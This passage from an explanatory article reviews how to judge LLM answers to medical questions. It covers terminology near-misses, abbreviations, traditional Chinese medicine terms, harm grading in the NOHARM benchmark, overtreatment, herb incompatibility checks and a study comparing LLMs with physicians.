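*MTDiag* (2026), a diagnostic dataset, gives the example of a model that outputs the code for a heart attack when the reference answer is the code for a heart attack caused by a blockage in one particular artery. Both codes come from ICD-10, an international catalogue of diseases that runs from broad chapters down to exact conditions. The model's answer is broadly correct, and *MTDiag* treats it as under-specified rather than as a categorical error.

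Near misses like this are common. *H-DDx* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) asked 22 LLMs for five possible diagnoses for each of 730 simulated patients. The resulting 80,300 diagnoses used 4,905 different wordings for 1,507 ICD-10 codes, or about three wordings per code. A reviewer who marks down every unfamiliar phrase would mostly be penalizing synonyms.

Lim and colleagues then gave partial credit for each level of the catalogue that a diagnosis shared with the correct one. MediPhi, a medical model, rose from 20th place to second because it often named the right family of diseases but not the exact disease. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a different model, whose accuracy stayed high for the broad and finer categories and dropped mainly at the exact code.

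This partial credit is a poor guide to treatment because the catalogue groups many diseases by organ. For the woman with acute cystitis, "urinary tract infection, site not specified" shares two of the four levels with the correct diagnosis and would score 50%. Pyelonephritis shares only the chapter and would score 29%, while migraine would score 0%. But the 50% answer omits the site of infection, which determines the antibiotic, and the 29% answer gives the wrong site.

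A reviewer can test a broad term by listing the conditions it covers and checking whether they would all get the same treatment in this patient.

### Misread abbreviations

The "n3" example comes from Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues (2026), in *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists*. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo, by then an old model, rewrite 63 psychiatric notes in language that patients could follow, and three psychiatrists compared each version with the original. The team had translated the notes from German, which may have made a German pack size harder to recognise. A newer model would probably make fewer such errors, but any it did make would look just as normal to a reader without the original note.

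Clinicians misread abbreviations too. "MR" can mean mitral regurgitation (a leaking heart valve) or modified release (a type of tablet). *Deciphering Abbreviations in Malaysian Clinical Notes Using Machine Learning* cites a survey in which 9 to 12% of Malaysian physicians had made wrong diagnoses and given wrong treatment because they misread an abbreviation. *No BLT*, a review of acronyms in medical records, cites a study in which only 57% of orthopaedic surgeons correctly interpreted acronyms from their own specialty.

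A reviewer may misread an abbreviation in the same way the LLM did. Before the review starts, the organisers should ask someone from the clinic that wrote the notes to list the meaning of every abbreviation, and give reviewers that list with the record.

### Chinese terms and Western terms

Practitioners of traditional Chinese medicine use syndrome differentiation to identify a syndrome, which is a pattern in the symptoms, tongue and pulse. They then choose a treatment principle, such as "soothe the liver and strengthen the spleen", and pick herbs to fit it. In this theory, the liver and spleen are groups of functions that don't correspond neatly to the anatomical organs. A Western medical phrase about the liver can therefore sound right but give a practitioner no basis for a prescription.

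In *Performance Assessment of ChatGPT-4.0 and ChatGLM Series in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) gave four LLMs the records of 87 published cases of fatty liver disease and asked for the syndrome, the treatment principles and the reasons for both. Three senior practitioners scored the answers independently. They recorded conceptual confusion where a Western description of disease or a Western treatment goal replaced the Chinese analysis. Examples were "regulating liver function", "preventing liver fibrosis", "improving fatty liver" and "enhancing digestive absorption function".

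| Model | Cases with confusion | Agreement with experts on the syndrome | Cases with a reasonable herbal formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4.0 | 32 of 87 | 49% | 82 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 1 | 57% | 86 |
| ChatGLM4 | 0 | 52% | 65 |
| ChatGLM4 with expert guidance | 0 | 56% | 74 |

The ChatGLM models come from China, and the researchers suspect that ChatGPT's confusion comes from its mostly English training data. Western terms alone didn't count against an answer, and answers could earn a point in another part of the form for using ultrasound or liver tests in the assessment.

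The two models with no terminology confusion still missed almost half of the experts' syndrome elements, so using terms correctly didn't guarantee a correct diagnosis. ChatGPT confused terms in 32 of the 87 cases, but the practitioners accepted its formula in 82, so at least 27 of the confused answers came with a reasonable formula. The confusion score is useful for comparing how well models know the field, but most of the errors it counted probably wouldn't have changed the prescription.

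#### Terms with several meanings

Terms can also be ambiguous within Chinese medicine. *TCM-3CEval* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that international models misunderstood terms whose meaning shifts from one classical text to another, and it names "Qi Zhi" as a term that remains hard for models. A follow-up, *TCM-5CEval* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), tested 15 models and found that all of them scored lower on classical texts than on core knowledge. GPT-5 scored 0.75 on core knowledge and 0.52 on classical texts. Problems with explaining classical terminology were among the most frequent in written answers. Neither benchmark scores ambiguous terms separately, so the size of that problem is unknown.

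In a 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence for Traditional Chinese Medicine classic formula development*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues name terminology ambiguity as the first of three types of hallucination in LLM answers about Chinese medicine. They based the list on published studies and their own analysis. Their example is *qingre*, "clearing heat", which can refer to lowering a fever, reducing inflammation or regulating metabolism. If a model takes the wrong sense from a classical text, the error can carry through to its recommendation, and only an expert is likely to notice. They report that no benchmark yet measures these errors and propose one called TCM-Hallu. Until it exists, reviewers can write the intended sense beside each ambiguous term on the expected list and check whether the recommended herbs fit it.

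#### Limiting the vocabulary

Developers can also restrict a model to approved terms. *Evidence-Based Intelligent Diagnostic and Therapeutic Visualization System with Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a knowledge graph, a database of 241 syndromes, 1,263 symptoms and 2,485 links between them. The system matches the patient's words to the listed symptoms, first by exact wording, then by similar meaning, then by similar spelling, and uses the LLM only if all three fail. It then narrows down the syndromes linked to those symptoms.

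The system produced about 32% less non-standard output than unrestricted LLMs, so roughly two-thirds of it remained. On more than 2,000 real records, the system's first choice of syndrome was right 47% of the time, against 20% for DeepSeek R1 and 11% for HuatuoGPT-Vision, a medical model. The accuracy comparison didn't include a version of the system without the graph, so it's unclear how much of the accuracy gain came from the restriction.

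The graph also leaves out most of the 1,000 or more syndromes in the literature. A patient with one of the missing syndromes may get a standard term for the wrong condition, which is harder to spot than an odd phrase.

### Telling harmless wording from a fault

A reviewer who stops at an odd or vague term can work through four steps:

1. Write down what the term will mean to the person who acts on it.
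2. Look for a second meaning that this reader could plausibly take. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) has a similar rule for labelling clinical conversations, under which imprecise words count as ambiguous only if concrete meanings compete.
3. Compare the drug, dose, test, referral and follow-up under each meaning. If they are the same, the wording is harmless.
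4. If they differ, check whether the rest of the answer settles the matter. "Urinary infection" does little damage in a plan that goes on to rule out a kidney infection, though somebody should correct it before it goes into the record alone.

An old disease name is usually acceptable at step 3. Doctors renamed non-alcoholic fatty liver disease in 2020 and again later, and *The PCOS‐to‐PMOS shift in the broader history of nomenclature changes* notes that no study has shown better health outcomes from the change. If an LLM uses the original name, a comment from the reviewer is enough.

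The same steps answer much of the objection that strict marking rewards textbook phrasing and penalises plain language. In *Clinically grounded evaluation of large language models for traditional Chinese medicine*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) worry that standardised scoring could teach models to produce approved phrases while their reasoning drifts away from practice. They don't present measurements to support this, but the worry is reasonable. It also applies to Western medicine, where "bladder infection" is a better term for most patients than "acute uncomplicated cystitis".

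Software that rewards matching words can make this worse. *MMIR-TCM* (Luo, Chae and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure for descriptions of the tongue that treats "pale" and "pale white" as nearly the same and gives the tongue's colour and shape four times the weight of minor details. Its best model scored 84 out of 100 on word overlap and 0.63 out of 1 on the new measure. The scales aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that a description can share most of its wording with an expert's and still get important features wrong.

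Plain language can also change the meaning. In the psychiatric notes, GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote "No suicidality" to say that the patient "does not express any suicidal thoughts". Suicidality also covers intentions and behaviour, so the plainer version leaves out part of the doctor's assessment. Zhou and colleagues accept this limit, and say that alternative interpretations must still meet explicit criteria and safety requirements.

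### Scoring terminology on its own

Reviewers should score terminology separately, and count a terminology error as a safety error only if it would change what somebody does. The rubric in *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026) is similar, giving 2 points for no language errors, 1 for errors that leave the meaning intact and 0 for errors that alter it. But its test is too broad for judging safety in treatment plans, because a change of meaning doesn't always affect care.

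On the short model form, a terminology score of 2 or 3 never affects the harm row. A score of 0 always does, because it means that a wrong term changes the diagnosis or treatment. A score of 1 means that a term is vague and could mislead. In that case, the reviewer goes through the four steps and lowers the harm score only if the plausible meanings lead to different care and the rest of the answer doesn't make clear which meaning applies.

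One plan for the woman with cystitis might say "water infection" and "kidney blood test" throughout but treat her correctly. It would score 2 for terminology and 3 for harm. A second plan might use the correct terms except that it calls her illness pyelonephritis. It would score 0 for terminology and lower for harm, because she could get treatment she doesn't need. A simple count of clumsy terms would rank the second plan higher. For each term that lowers a harm score, the reviewer should write down the action it would have changed, so that a colleague can check the judgement.

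## Grading the harm each fault could do

A simple count of faults, like coverage and precision, ignores how harmful each fault is. For the 34-year-old woman with cystitis, it treats a needless CT scan as just as bad as a missing question about fever. The harm row on the short model form deals with this for one plan at a time. Comparing dozens of systems on the same patients takes more preparation, because researchers have to decide beforehand how much harm each possible fault could do.

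### What counts as severe harm

Researchers can borrow harm categories from the World Health Organization (WHO). *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) uses five: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. Harm is severe if the patient develops symptoms that need life-saving or other major treatment and that shorten life or cause major lasting damage. Clinicians graded 259 bad next steps that the researchers had given to LLMs, and judged 13 of the steps harmless.

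The grade describes what could happen if somebody followed the advice as written. Most women with cystitis symptoms don't have a kidney infection, so failing to ask about fever usually does no harm. Reviewers therefore have to agree whether they are grading the likely outcome or the worst plausible one. Otherwise, two careful reviewers can give the same fault different grades.

### How NOHARM grades an action

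*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) is the most thorough attempt to grade harm in advance. The benchmark uses electronic consultations, in which a primary care physician writes to a specialist about a patient and the specialist replies based on the record.

The researchers started with 4,356 consultations at Stanford Health Care from 2023 and 2024. Three physicians picked 149 candidates, and specialists approved 100 of them, ten in each of ten specialties such as cardiology and dermatology. The researchers changed incidental details, such as exact ages and laboratory values, to protect patients' identities. They also added clarifying information to some cases, so the benchmark is a weak test of whether an LLM notices a missing fact.

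An LLM then proposed 20 changes to each case, such as an extra illness in the patient's history. Specialists chose the ten per case that should not affect the advice. The resulting 1,000 variants test whether a system gives the same recommendations when irrelevant details change.

To list what a system might recommend, the team asked eight LLMs for good and bad actions in each case. After merging duplicates, they had 4,249 actions, or about 42 per case. Some were as specific as a prescription for nitrofurantoin with its dose and duration. An action that none of the eight models proposed may be missing from the list. If so, the benchmark can't record a system's failure to recommend it.

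Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action without seeing one another's ratings. They used a scale from 1 to 9 based on the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, an established procedure for collecting expert judgements. Each physician judged whether an action's expected benefits outweighed its expected harms, and the rating's distance from 5 gave the severity.

| Score | Verdict on the action | Harm if the answer gets it wrong | Weight |
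|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Should be recommended | Severe, if left out | 24 |
| 8 | Should be recommended | Moderate, if left out | 8 |
| 7 | Should be recommended | Mild, if left out | 1 |
| 4–6 | Uncertain | No harm grade | ⅓ |
| 3 | Should not be recommended | Mild, if recommended | 1 |
| 2 | Should not be recommended | Moderate, if recommended | 8 |
| 1 | Should not be recommended | Severe, if recommended | 24 |

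An action counts as severe only if all three raters agree that it is. Otherwise it drops one level, so an action rated 9, 9 and 8 counts as moderate and has a third of the weight of a severe one. Wu and colleagues adopted this rule because severe ratings are noisy and have the greatest effect on the score. They report that the raters agreed on 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions, but they define agreement as ratings within two points of each other. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 therefore count as agreement, although they stand for mild, moderate and severe harm. The figure is good evidence that the experts agreed on what to do, but weaker evidence that they agreed on how dangerous it would be not to do it.

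Requiring raters to be unanimous suits a benchmark that compares systems, because one alarmed rater can't decide the ranking, but it doesn't suit a hospital's own review, where a single severe rating should still trigger a discussion.

The researchers chose the weights of 1, 8 and 24 by trying many combinations and taking the lowest at which the ranking of systems barely changed when the weights changed slightly. The weights are not a judgement that severe harm is 24 times as bad as mild harm. The ranking is fairly robust, but the scores themselves depend on the weights.

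### Scoring one answer

Suppose the woman comes back with a fever and pain in her side, and the diagnosis is now a kidney infection. In this invented example, the raters consider four actions appropriate:

- start an antibiotic that treats kidney infection (weight 24)
- send a urine sample for culture (weight 8)
- offer paracetamol for the pain (weight 1)
- phone her in two days (weight 1)

The weights add up to 34. An answer that leaves out only the antibiotic covers three of the four actions, or 75%. Its weighted recall is (8 + 1 + 1) / 34, or 29%. If it recommends nothing inappropriate, its precision is 100%. The main NOHARM score is the weighted F1:

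F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.29 / 1.29 ≈ 0.45

If the answer names the right antibiotic at the wrong dose, that action earns half credit. Recall is then (12 + 8 + 1 + 1) / 34, or 65%, and F1 is 0.79.

| Answer | Actions covered | Weighted recall | Weighted precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the antibiotic | 3 of 4 | 29% | 100% | 0.45 |
| Leaves out the paracetamol | 3 of 4 | 97% | 100% | 0.99 |
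| Right antibiotic, wrong dose | 3 of 4, and one in part | 65% | 100% | 0.79 |
| Everything, plus one severely harmful action | 4 of 4 | 100% | 59% | 0.74 |
| Everything, plus 30 tests of uncertain value | 4 of 4 | 100% | 77% | 0.87 |

The first two rows show what the weights are for. Both answers cover 75% of the actions, and their scores are 0.45 and 0.99.

The other rows show three quirks in the scoring. Half credit can be too generous, since even a quarter of the proper dose would earn 12 of the 24 points. A severe omission lowers the score more than a severe commission, to 0.45 rather than 0.74, even though both faults are severe. This is because the answer that omits the antibiotic loses the credit for it and also takes the penalty, while the answer with the harmful action takes only the penalty. And 30 uncertain tests, at a third of a point each, lose fewer points than one wrong dose.

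With less steep weights of 1, 2 and 4, the answer without the antibiotic would have a recall of 4 out of 8 and an F1 of 0.67. Because F1 depends on the weights, it is mainly useful for comparing answers scored with the same weights.

### What NOHARM found

Wu and colleagues tested 45 LLMs and four clinical retrieval tools, which search medical articles and guidelines and base their answers on the results. The main analysis covers the retrieval tools and 20 recent LLMs. Systems made errors with the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, and that share was higher for weaker models.

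The researchers also scored an imaginary adviser that recommends nothing at all. It had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases.

| Adviser | Cases with potential for severe harm |
|---|---|
| LiSA, a retrieval tool from AMBOSS | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.5, the best general model | 8.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, the worst general model | 24.6% |
| Doing nothing | 37% |

AMBOSS's own announcement, *Independent benchmark* (2026), identifies LiSA as the 2.9% system. Klaus and MacCarthy's commentary, *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (2026), names the general models.

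An adviser that recommends nothing makes every possible error of omission and none of commission, so its figure means that only 37 of the 100 cases contained an action that all three raters thought severely dangerous to leave out. If about four-fifths of the worst model's severe errors were omissions, it missed something critical in roughly 20 of those 37 cases, which is more than half. The best system could have done so in at most about three. The gap between systems and the worst model's failure rate are therefore both larger than they look.

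Systems did worse when irrelevant details changed, but the retrieval tools were less affected than the general models. When the researchers asked for complete advice, in either 200 or 500 words, the general models improved and the retrieval tools got worse. The researchers think the retrieval tools' makers had already written careful instructions into them.

Having one LLM revise another's answer sometimes helped. A reviewing model from a different company raised F1 by 2.6 percentage points more than a model checking its own work did, probably because models from different companies make different mistakes. The gains depended on a strong model going last, and a badly ordered team could do worse than a single model.

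#### Are clinical tools safer than general models?

The four retrieval tools beat the four best general models under every set of instructions that the NOHARM team tried, but the differences in severe-harm rates among the retrieval tools were small enough to be due to chance. AMBOSS and Doximity have still both claimed first place. AMBOSS bases its claim on the full benchmark, where it reports a weighted F1 of 86%, while Doximity cites what it calls the study's "real-world clinical sample". Both claims may be true, but neither is a good reason to choose one tool over the other.

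EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* describes contrary evidence from NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, where three general models beat two clinical tools on 100 questions from physicians. One of the losing tools was OpenEvidence, which AMBOSS lists among the tools in NOHARM. The NYU graders scored correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, while NOHARM rewards covering a long list of actions for a difficult patient, so a tool could easily do well on one and badly on the other. The two studies also tested different versions of the general models, and companies have since released newer ones. The safest conclusion is that a hospital should test the current version of a tool on its own kind of question.

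#### The December 2025 figures

Many articles still quote the first version of the NOHARM paper, from December 2025. It covered 31 LLMs and reported potential for severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, with omissions making up 76.6% of errors. The rise to 24.6% in the revised version isn't evidence that models got worse, because the team changed the study and tested a different set of systems. Citations of NOHARM are therefore clearer if they give the version.

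### Why the rates are not accident rates

Klaus and MacCarthy write that the best general model gives health answers with the potential for severe harm "almost one in ten times". That figure comes from 100 difficult questions that physicians sent to specialists, not from everyday questions that people ask a chatbot. The researchers say that the results may not apply to straightforward primary care or to patients in hospital, and that the scores are not rates of real clinical events. A severe error on the rubric may not injure a patient, because the answer usually goes to a physician who may already know what it left out, and because the patient may escape harm by chance.

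Several features of the method push the reported rates up. The automated grader, which the team checked against physicians, is strict about anything an answer implies but doesn't state. A plan that refers the woman to hospital for intravenous antibiotics may lose credit for not mentioning a blood test that any hospital would do. Many omissions were counselling and follow-up steps, which both LLMs and physicians may not treat as their job in a reply to a colleague. The researchers suggest that some of these omissions reflect the danger of treating an answer as complete more than a fault in the answer itself.

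The unanimity rule lowers the rates, because an omission that two of the three raters called severe counts as moderate. Nobody has published how much the two effects offset each other. Both effects apply to every system, so they distort comparisons between systems much less than they distort the absolute rates.

The raters were mostly specialists at academic hospitals, where tests and referrals are easier to get. A family doctor in a small town might rate some of the expected actions as uncertain. If so, advice that would be sensible there loses points on NOHARM, and a Kenyan clinic would need its own ratings.

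### Harm from too much care

The raters judged only medical harm to the patient and ignored cost and waiting times. Wu and colleagues say that many wasteful actions fell into the uncertain category, which carries almost no weight. A system could therefore score well on NOHARM while ordering far more than patients need, as in the row with 30 uncertain tests.

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish harm, which includes withholding care a patient needs, from overburden, which is recommending more care than the patient needs. For each patient, physicians and five LLMs answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, whether the patient should see a clinician in person, and whether to order a test, referral or other medical resource. The cases included posts from an online medical forum, messages from cancer patients and examination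 questions.

Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. But the physicians had an advantage, because the researchers used the majority vote of three physicians as the correct answer for each case and then scored the same three physicians against it. On a yes-or-no question, at least two of the three always agree with the majority, so the physicians' average score can't fall below two-thirds, however much they disagree.

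A fairer comparison uses the versions of the cases in which the researchers had switched the patient's sex, after removing cases where sex could matter. No physician saw two versions of the same case, so the physicians who read these had no part in setting the correct answer. The paper gives accuracy and balanced accuracy for each group, and together they are enough to estimate both kinds of error. Let *s* be the share of needed visits that a group recommended and *r* the share of needless visits that it avoided. If 85% of the patients needed a visit, then:

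accuracy = 0.85*s* + 0.15*r*

balanced accuracy = (*s* + *r*) / 2

For GPT-4o, the two figures are 0.896 and 0.824, which gives *s* = 0.93 and *r* = 0.72. The 85% is an assumption, but it fits the paper's statement that always giving the more common answer would be right 83.8% to 85.5% of the time.

| | Recommended a visit to patients who didn't need one | Missed patients who needed one |
|---|---|---|
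| Physicians | 20% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 31% | 19% |
| MedGemma-27B | 38% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 54% | 38% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74% | 2% |

These are rough estimates, and the first column depends on only about 100 patients, so the gap between GPT-4o and the physicians could be chance. Llama's 74% is too large to be chance. Llama missed almost nobody who needed a visit because it sent nearly everyone for one. A review that graded only omissions would rank it first, ahead of the physicians. All five models are old, so the table is better evidence about how to score triage than about what current systems do.

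The wording of a message also changed the models' advice. One person described stomach pain with both diarrhoea and constipation after a spicy lunch, and neither the physicians nor any of the five models recommended tests. When the researchers added a few hedging words, such as "might" and "possibly", all five models recommended tests, while the physicians still did not. Hedging could also lead the models to recommend less care. A cancer patient had found swallowing difficult and painful for a week, and physicians recommended a visit and tests. After a similar rewrite of the message, four of the five models recommended neither.

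#### Omitting and overtreating at once

NOHARM found mostly omissions, while *Sense and Sensitivity* found that LLMs recommended too much care. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. A cautious system will say yes to "Does this patient need a test?" without having to know which one, but writing a plan requires it to think of the particular test among dozens. An LLM might recommend too much care by sending the woman with cystitis to the emergency department "to be safe", yet omit the most important question, which is whether she has a fever.

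Excess care can also harm patients medically, since a needless scan may find a harmless lump that leads to a biopsy. It takes appointments from other patients too, which no rating of a single plan can capture. Gourabathina and colleagues warn that LLM triage could add to clinics' workload instead of reducing it. That extra work matters, but it doesn't cancel out severe omissions. Catching one kidney infection is worth ten needless blood tests, but catching one mild rash probably isn't. Reviewers have to make that trade-off openly for each kind of patient.

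### Grading harm in a smaller review

A hospital reviewing 50 plans can use most of the method without rating 4,249 actions. The reviewers already have an expected list for each case, so they can grade the harm of leaving out each item, then add the few actions that would be dangerous to recommend for that patient, such as nitrofurantoin for a woman with an eGFR of 30.

Reviewers should score omissions and commissions in separate columns, because they need different remedies. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of answers to people seeking help, scores omission from 0 to 4 and commission from 0 to 3. An answer that refuses to help scores 4 for omission, and one that offers only help the person has already said they can't get scores 3. Clinical reviewers could treat a plan that refers a patient in a remote village to a specialist 300 kilometres away the same way. *IatroBench* also multiplies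 the omission score by the urgency of the case, which ranges from 1 when caution is the right answer to 4 for emergencies in which the first hour matters.

The organisers can easily add two imaginary answers. One recommends nothing, as in NOHARM, and its score measures how much of the danger comes from the patient's condition. The other recommends every test and referral on the list, including the needless ones. If the second answer scores better than a careful physician's plan, the form penalises excess care too lightly, and the organisers should raise the weight of needless actions before scoring any real answers.

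The organisers should list severe faults individually, as they do wrong doses, and note how many reviewers called each one severe. Two severe faults in a sample of 50 plans make a rate of 4%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. The hospital will find descriptions of the two faults more useful than the percentage, because it may be able to prevent both by changing the form or the instructions.

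## A complete review: prescriptions in traditional Chinese medicine

Reviewing a herbal prescription in traditional Chinese medicine requires every check described so far. The choice of herbs depends on examination findings such as the colour of the tongue. Each herb needs its own dose, some herbs must not go together, and the prescription has to use the field's own terms. In 2026, researchers had experts score LLMs and practising physicians on the same real patients, and published enough detail about the prescriptions to show what the scores did not reflect.

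### From examination to prescription

Practitioners collect findings in four ways. They inspect the patient, especially the tongue. They listen to the voice and breathing and notice smells. They ask questions, and they examine by touch, which includes feeling the pulse for its speed and quality ("wiry" or "slippery", for example). They then identify a syndrome from these findings, a step called syndrome differentiation. The treatment principle, the formula and the herb doses follow from the syndrome, in a sequence called *li-fa-fang-yao*.

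The table follows the chain for a hypothetical woman with chronic gastritis, an inflamed stomach lining.

| Step | Her case | What the reviewer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Examination | Bloating and belching, worse when she is upset; wiry pulse | Is every finding in the record? |
| Syndrome | Liver-qi stagnation: in the theory, vital energy (qi) has stopped flowing freely | Does it explain the tongue and pulse as well as the symptoms? |
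| Principle | Soothe the liver and settle the stomach | Does it address this syndrome? |
| Formula | Chaihu Shugan powder, a classical formula led by the root bupleurum | Does it carry out this principle? |
| Herbs and doses | Bupleurum, white peony, licorice and others, in grams | Are the doses safe and the herbs compatible? |

Another patient with gastritis might need different herbs. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, point out that the same disease can appear as spleen deficiency or stomach-yin deficiency, each with its own treatment. A plan that treats all gastritis alike is therefore too generic. In *Assessing the adherence of large language models to clinical practice guidelines*, which covered Chinese medicine guidelines, LLMs often lost marks for generic answers that ignored the patient's symptoms.

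The herbs in a formula also have traditional roles. The "sovereign" treats the main syndrome, "ministers" support it, "assistants" treat secondary symptoms or reduce toxicity, and a "courier" guides or harmonises the rest. At each follow-up visit, the practitioner adjusts the mix. In *Syndrome, Synergy, and Safety*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) give the example of a patient whose signs of heat have gone but whose spleen is still weak, so the practitioner removes gypsum and adds white atractylodes.

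LLMs lose most of their marks in the later parts of an answer. Liu and colleagues gave five models 30 cases from the Chinese licensing examination, and evaluators marked each part of the answers. The table gives the share of the available marks each model earned.

| Model | Syndrome | Principle | Formula | Herbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96% | 97% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 93% | 92% | 62% | 47% |
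| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89% | 91% | 42% | 33% |
| Grok 3 | 85% | 83% | 21% | 21% |
| GPT-4.5 | 62% | 79% | 22% | 21% |

Part of the drop may come from the marking, since an examiner may expect one formula where a practitioner could defend another. The models also date from early 2025. But models do sometimes choose a treatment that doesn't fit their diagnosis. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI tutors ready for the TCM classroom?*, describe a model that correctly diagnosed "liver fire invading the lung" and then prescribed a formula for a different syndrome. A reviewer who checked the diagnosis and formula separately might find each plausible, so the form needs a question about whether each step follows from the one before.

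### Herbs that must not go together

*A benchmark dataset for evaluating Syndrome Differentiation and Treatment* (2025) scores LLMs on 14 aspects of a plan, with incompatibility scored separately from herbs and doses. It defines incompatible combinations as those practitioners should avoid because they may weaken the treatment or make it more toxic. The best-known rules are two traditional lists, the Eighteen Incompatibilities and the Nineteen Mutual Antagonisms. These rules prohibit combining licorice with the seaweed sargassum, for example, or aconite with pinellia.

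Suppose the woman with gastritis also has a goitre, and an LLM adds sargassum, which practitioners use for goitre. Both parts of the plan look reasonable, but her formula contains licorice, so the plan now breaks a rule against combining the two herbs. To catch this, a reviewer has to compare every herb with every other. A prescription of 20 herbs contains 190 pairs, so software should do this check.

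The system in *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) checks each prescription against both lists before anyone sees it. It also applies official dose limits to 15 toxic herbs, bans 14 herbs in pregnancy, and flags patients under 14 or over 70 for human review. If a prescription fails, the model has to write a new one. The system never silently repairs it, which is sensible because deleting a herb could remove the ingredient that treats the syndrome.

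Checkers can contain different rules. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* lists 14 pairs for the Eighteen Incompatibilities and eight for the Nineteen Antagonisms, while Chen and colleagues list six core pairs for the first and ten for the second. Herbs can also have several names, so Chen and colleagues added synonyms to catch forbidden herbs listed under other names. Organisers should publish the list they used, including the synonyms.

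Chen and colleagues wrote 53 prompts to provoke unsafe prescriptions. GPT-5 broke a rule on 29% of them, DeepSeek-V3 on 26% and Llama 4 Scout on 33%. These rates don't apply to ordinary patients, and they include any use of a highly toxic herb, even without a conflict. They then trained smaller models on pairs of prescriptions, one safe and one with a forbidden herb added. The violation rate fell from 12% to 4% in one model but rose from 13% to 19% in another. They concluded that a separate checker is simpler and more reliable for fixed rules like these.

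Safety makes up a tenth of the overall quality score, and breaking one of the Eighteen Incompatibilities halves the safety part. A prescription that does this therefore loses only 0.05 out of 1. A dose counts as accurate if it is within 40% of the reference.

A rule checker can't determine whether a cooling herb suits a patient with a cold syndrome. The two traditional lists also don't cover clashes with Western medicines, such as salvia root with the blood thinner warfarin. The lists themselves are open to dispute. Chen and colleagues call the rules pharmacological facts, while Zhou and colleagues more cautiously refer to "traditionally incompatible" herbs. A classical goitre formula, Haizao Yuhu decoction, deliberately combines sargassum with licorice. The software should therefore flag every listed pair, and a senior practitioner should write down the reason for any exception.

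### Sixteen models and 60 physicians

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test comparing models' whole treatment plans with physicians', in *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine*. They collected 349 outpatient cases from 62 Chinese hospitals and picked 60 that covered a range of diseases. The cases were previously unpublished, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training.

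The researchers tested 16 LLMs, the strongest they could get in September 2025. Twelve were general models and four specialised in Chinese medicine. Each LLM answered all 60 cases. Sixty physicians from 47 hospitals answered six cases each, so every case had answers from six physicians. For each case, the LLMs and physicians were given the same written record, including descriptions of the tongue and pulse, and followed the same template. Five senior practitioners then scored the shuffled answers without knowing their source.

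Their form had nine dimensions, each scored from 1 to 5:

- diagnosis in Chinese medicine
- syndrome
- Western diagnosis
- treatment principle
- prescription
- ingredients
- amounts
- usage, meaning how to prepare and take the herbs
- medical advice

The leading general models clearly outscored the physicians. DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than the average of the six physicians in 58 of the 60 cases, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 57 each, and GPT-5 and o3 in 55 each. DeepSeek-R1's average lead was 0.67 points. The five experts agreed closely on most dimensions, so the result wasn't due to one enthusiastic rater.

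The physicians had practised for an average of 13.5 years, which made them a stronger comparison group than the junior doctors in the Kenyan study. They could choose cases close to their own field, but 11 worked in paediatrics and the youngest patient was 26. Ten worked in therapeutic massage and eight in acupuncture, while much of the form was about herbs. A group made up entirely of experienced herbal prescribers might have scored higher.

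Several models had their largest leads over the physicians in medical advice and usage, where they scored more than a point higher. Longer answers may have helped, as in the Kenyan study. The lead on the treatment principle was smaller. Length doesn't fully explain the results, because the leading models also matched or beat the physicians on syndromes and ingredients.

The researchers disclosed that one of the 16 models, BenCao, was their own adaptation of GPT-4o. BenCao beat the physicians in 46 cases and GPT-4o did so in 50, though BenCao had the better average rank. There is little sign of favouritism, since BenCao finished behind the strongest general models and the scorers didn't know which answers came from it. The other three specialised models scored well below the physicians.

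### What the scores left out

Xie and colleagues also found that most of the leading general models used more herbs and a higher total dose than the physicians did. Licorice was 26 percentage points more common in the LLMs' prescriptions than in the physicians', which also creates more chances for herbs to clash. When both groups prescribed bupleurum, the LLMs gave an average of 7.6 g more. They gave less of several other herbs, including 2.8 g less of salvia root, so the higher totals came from longer formulas and larger doses of particular herbs.

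Some prescriptions included costly ginseng or dendrobium, or products from protected or endangered animals, such as pangolin scales. Physicians tended to keep formulas shorter and cheaper, and they often planned to adjust them at the next visit. The form had no row for cost, number of herbs or possible harm. Its row for amounts compared them with physicians' habits, so it doesn't show whether any dose was dangerous.

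Xie and colleagues also found that general models added diagnoses. For a patient with a cough, Gemini 2.5 Pro added insomnia and then a sedative herb, sour jujube seed, to treat it. For a patient with kidney disease, GPT-5 added atrial fibrillation, high uric acid and a history of anticoagulant treatment.

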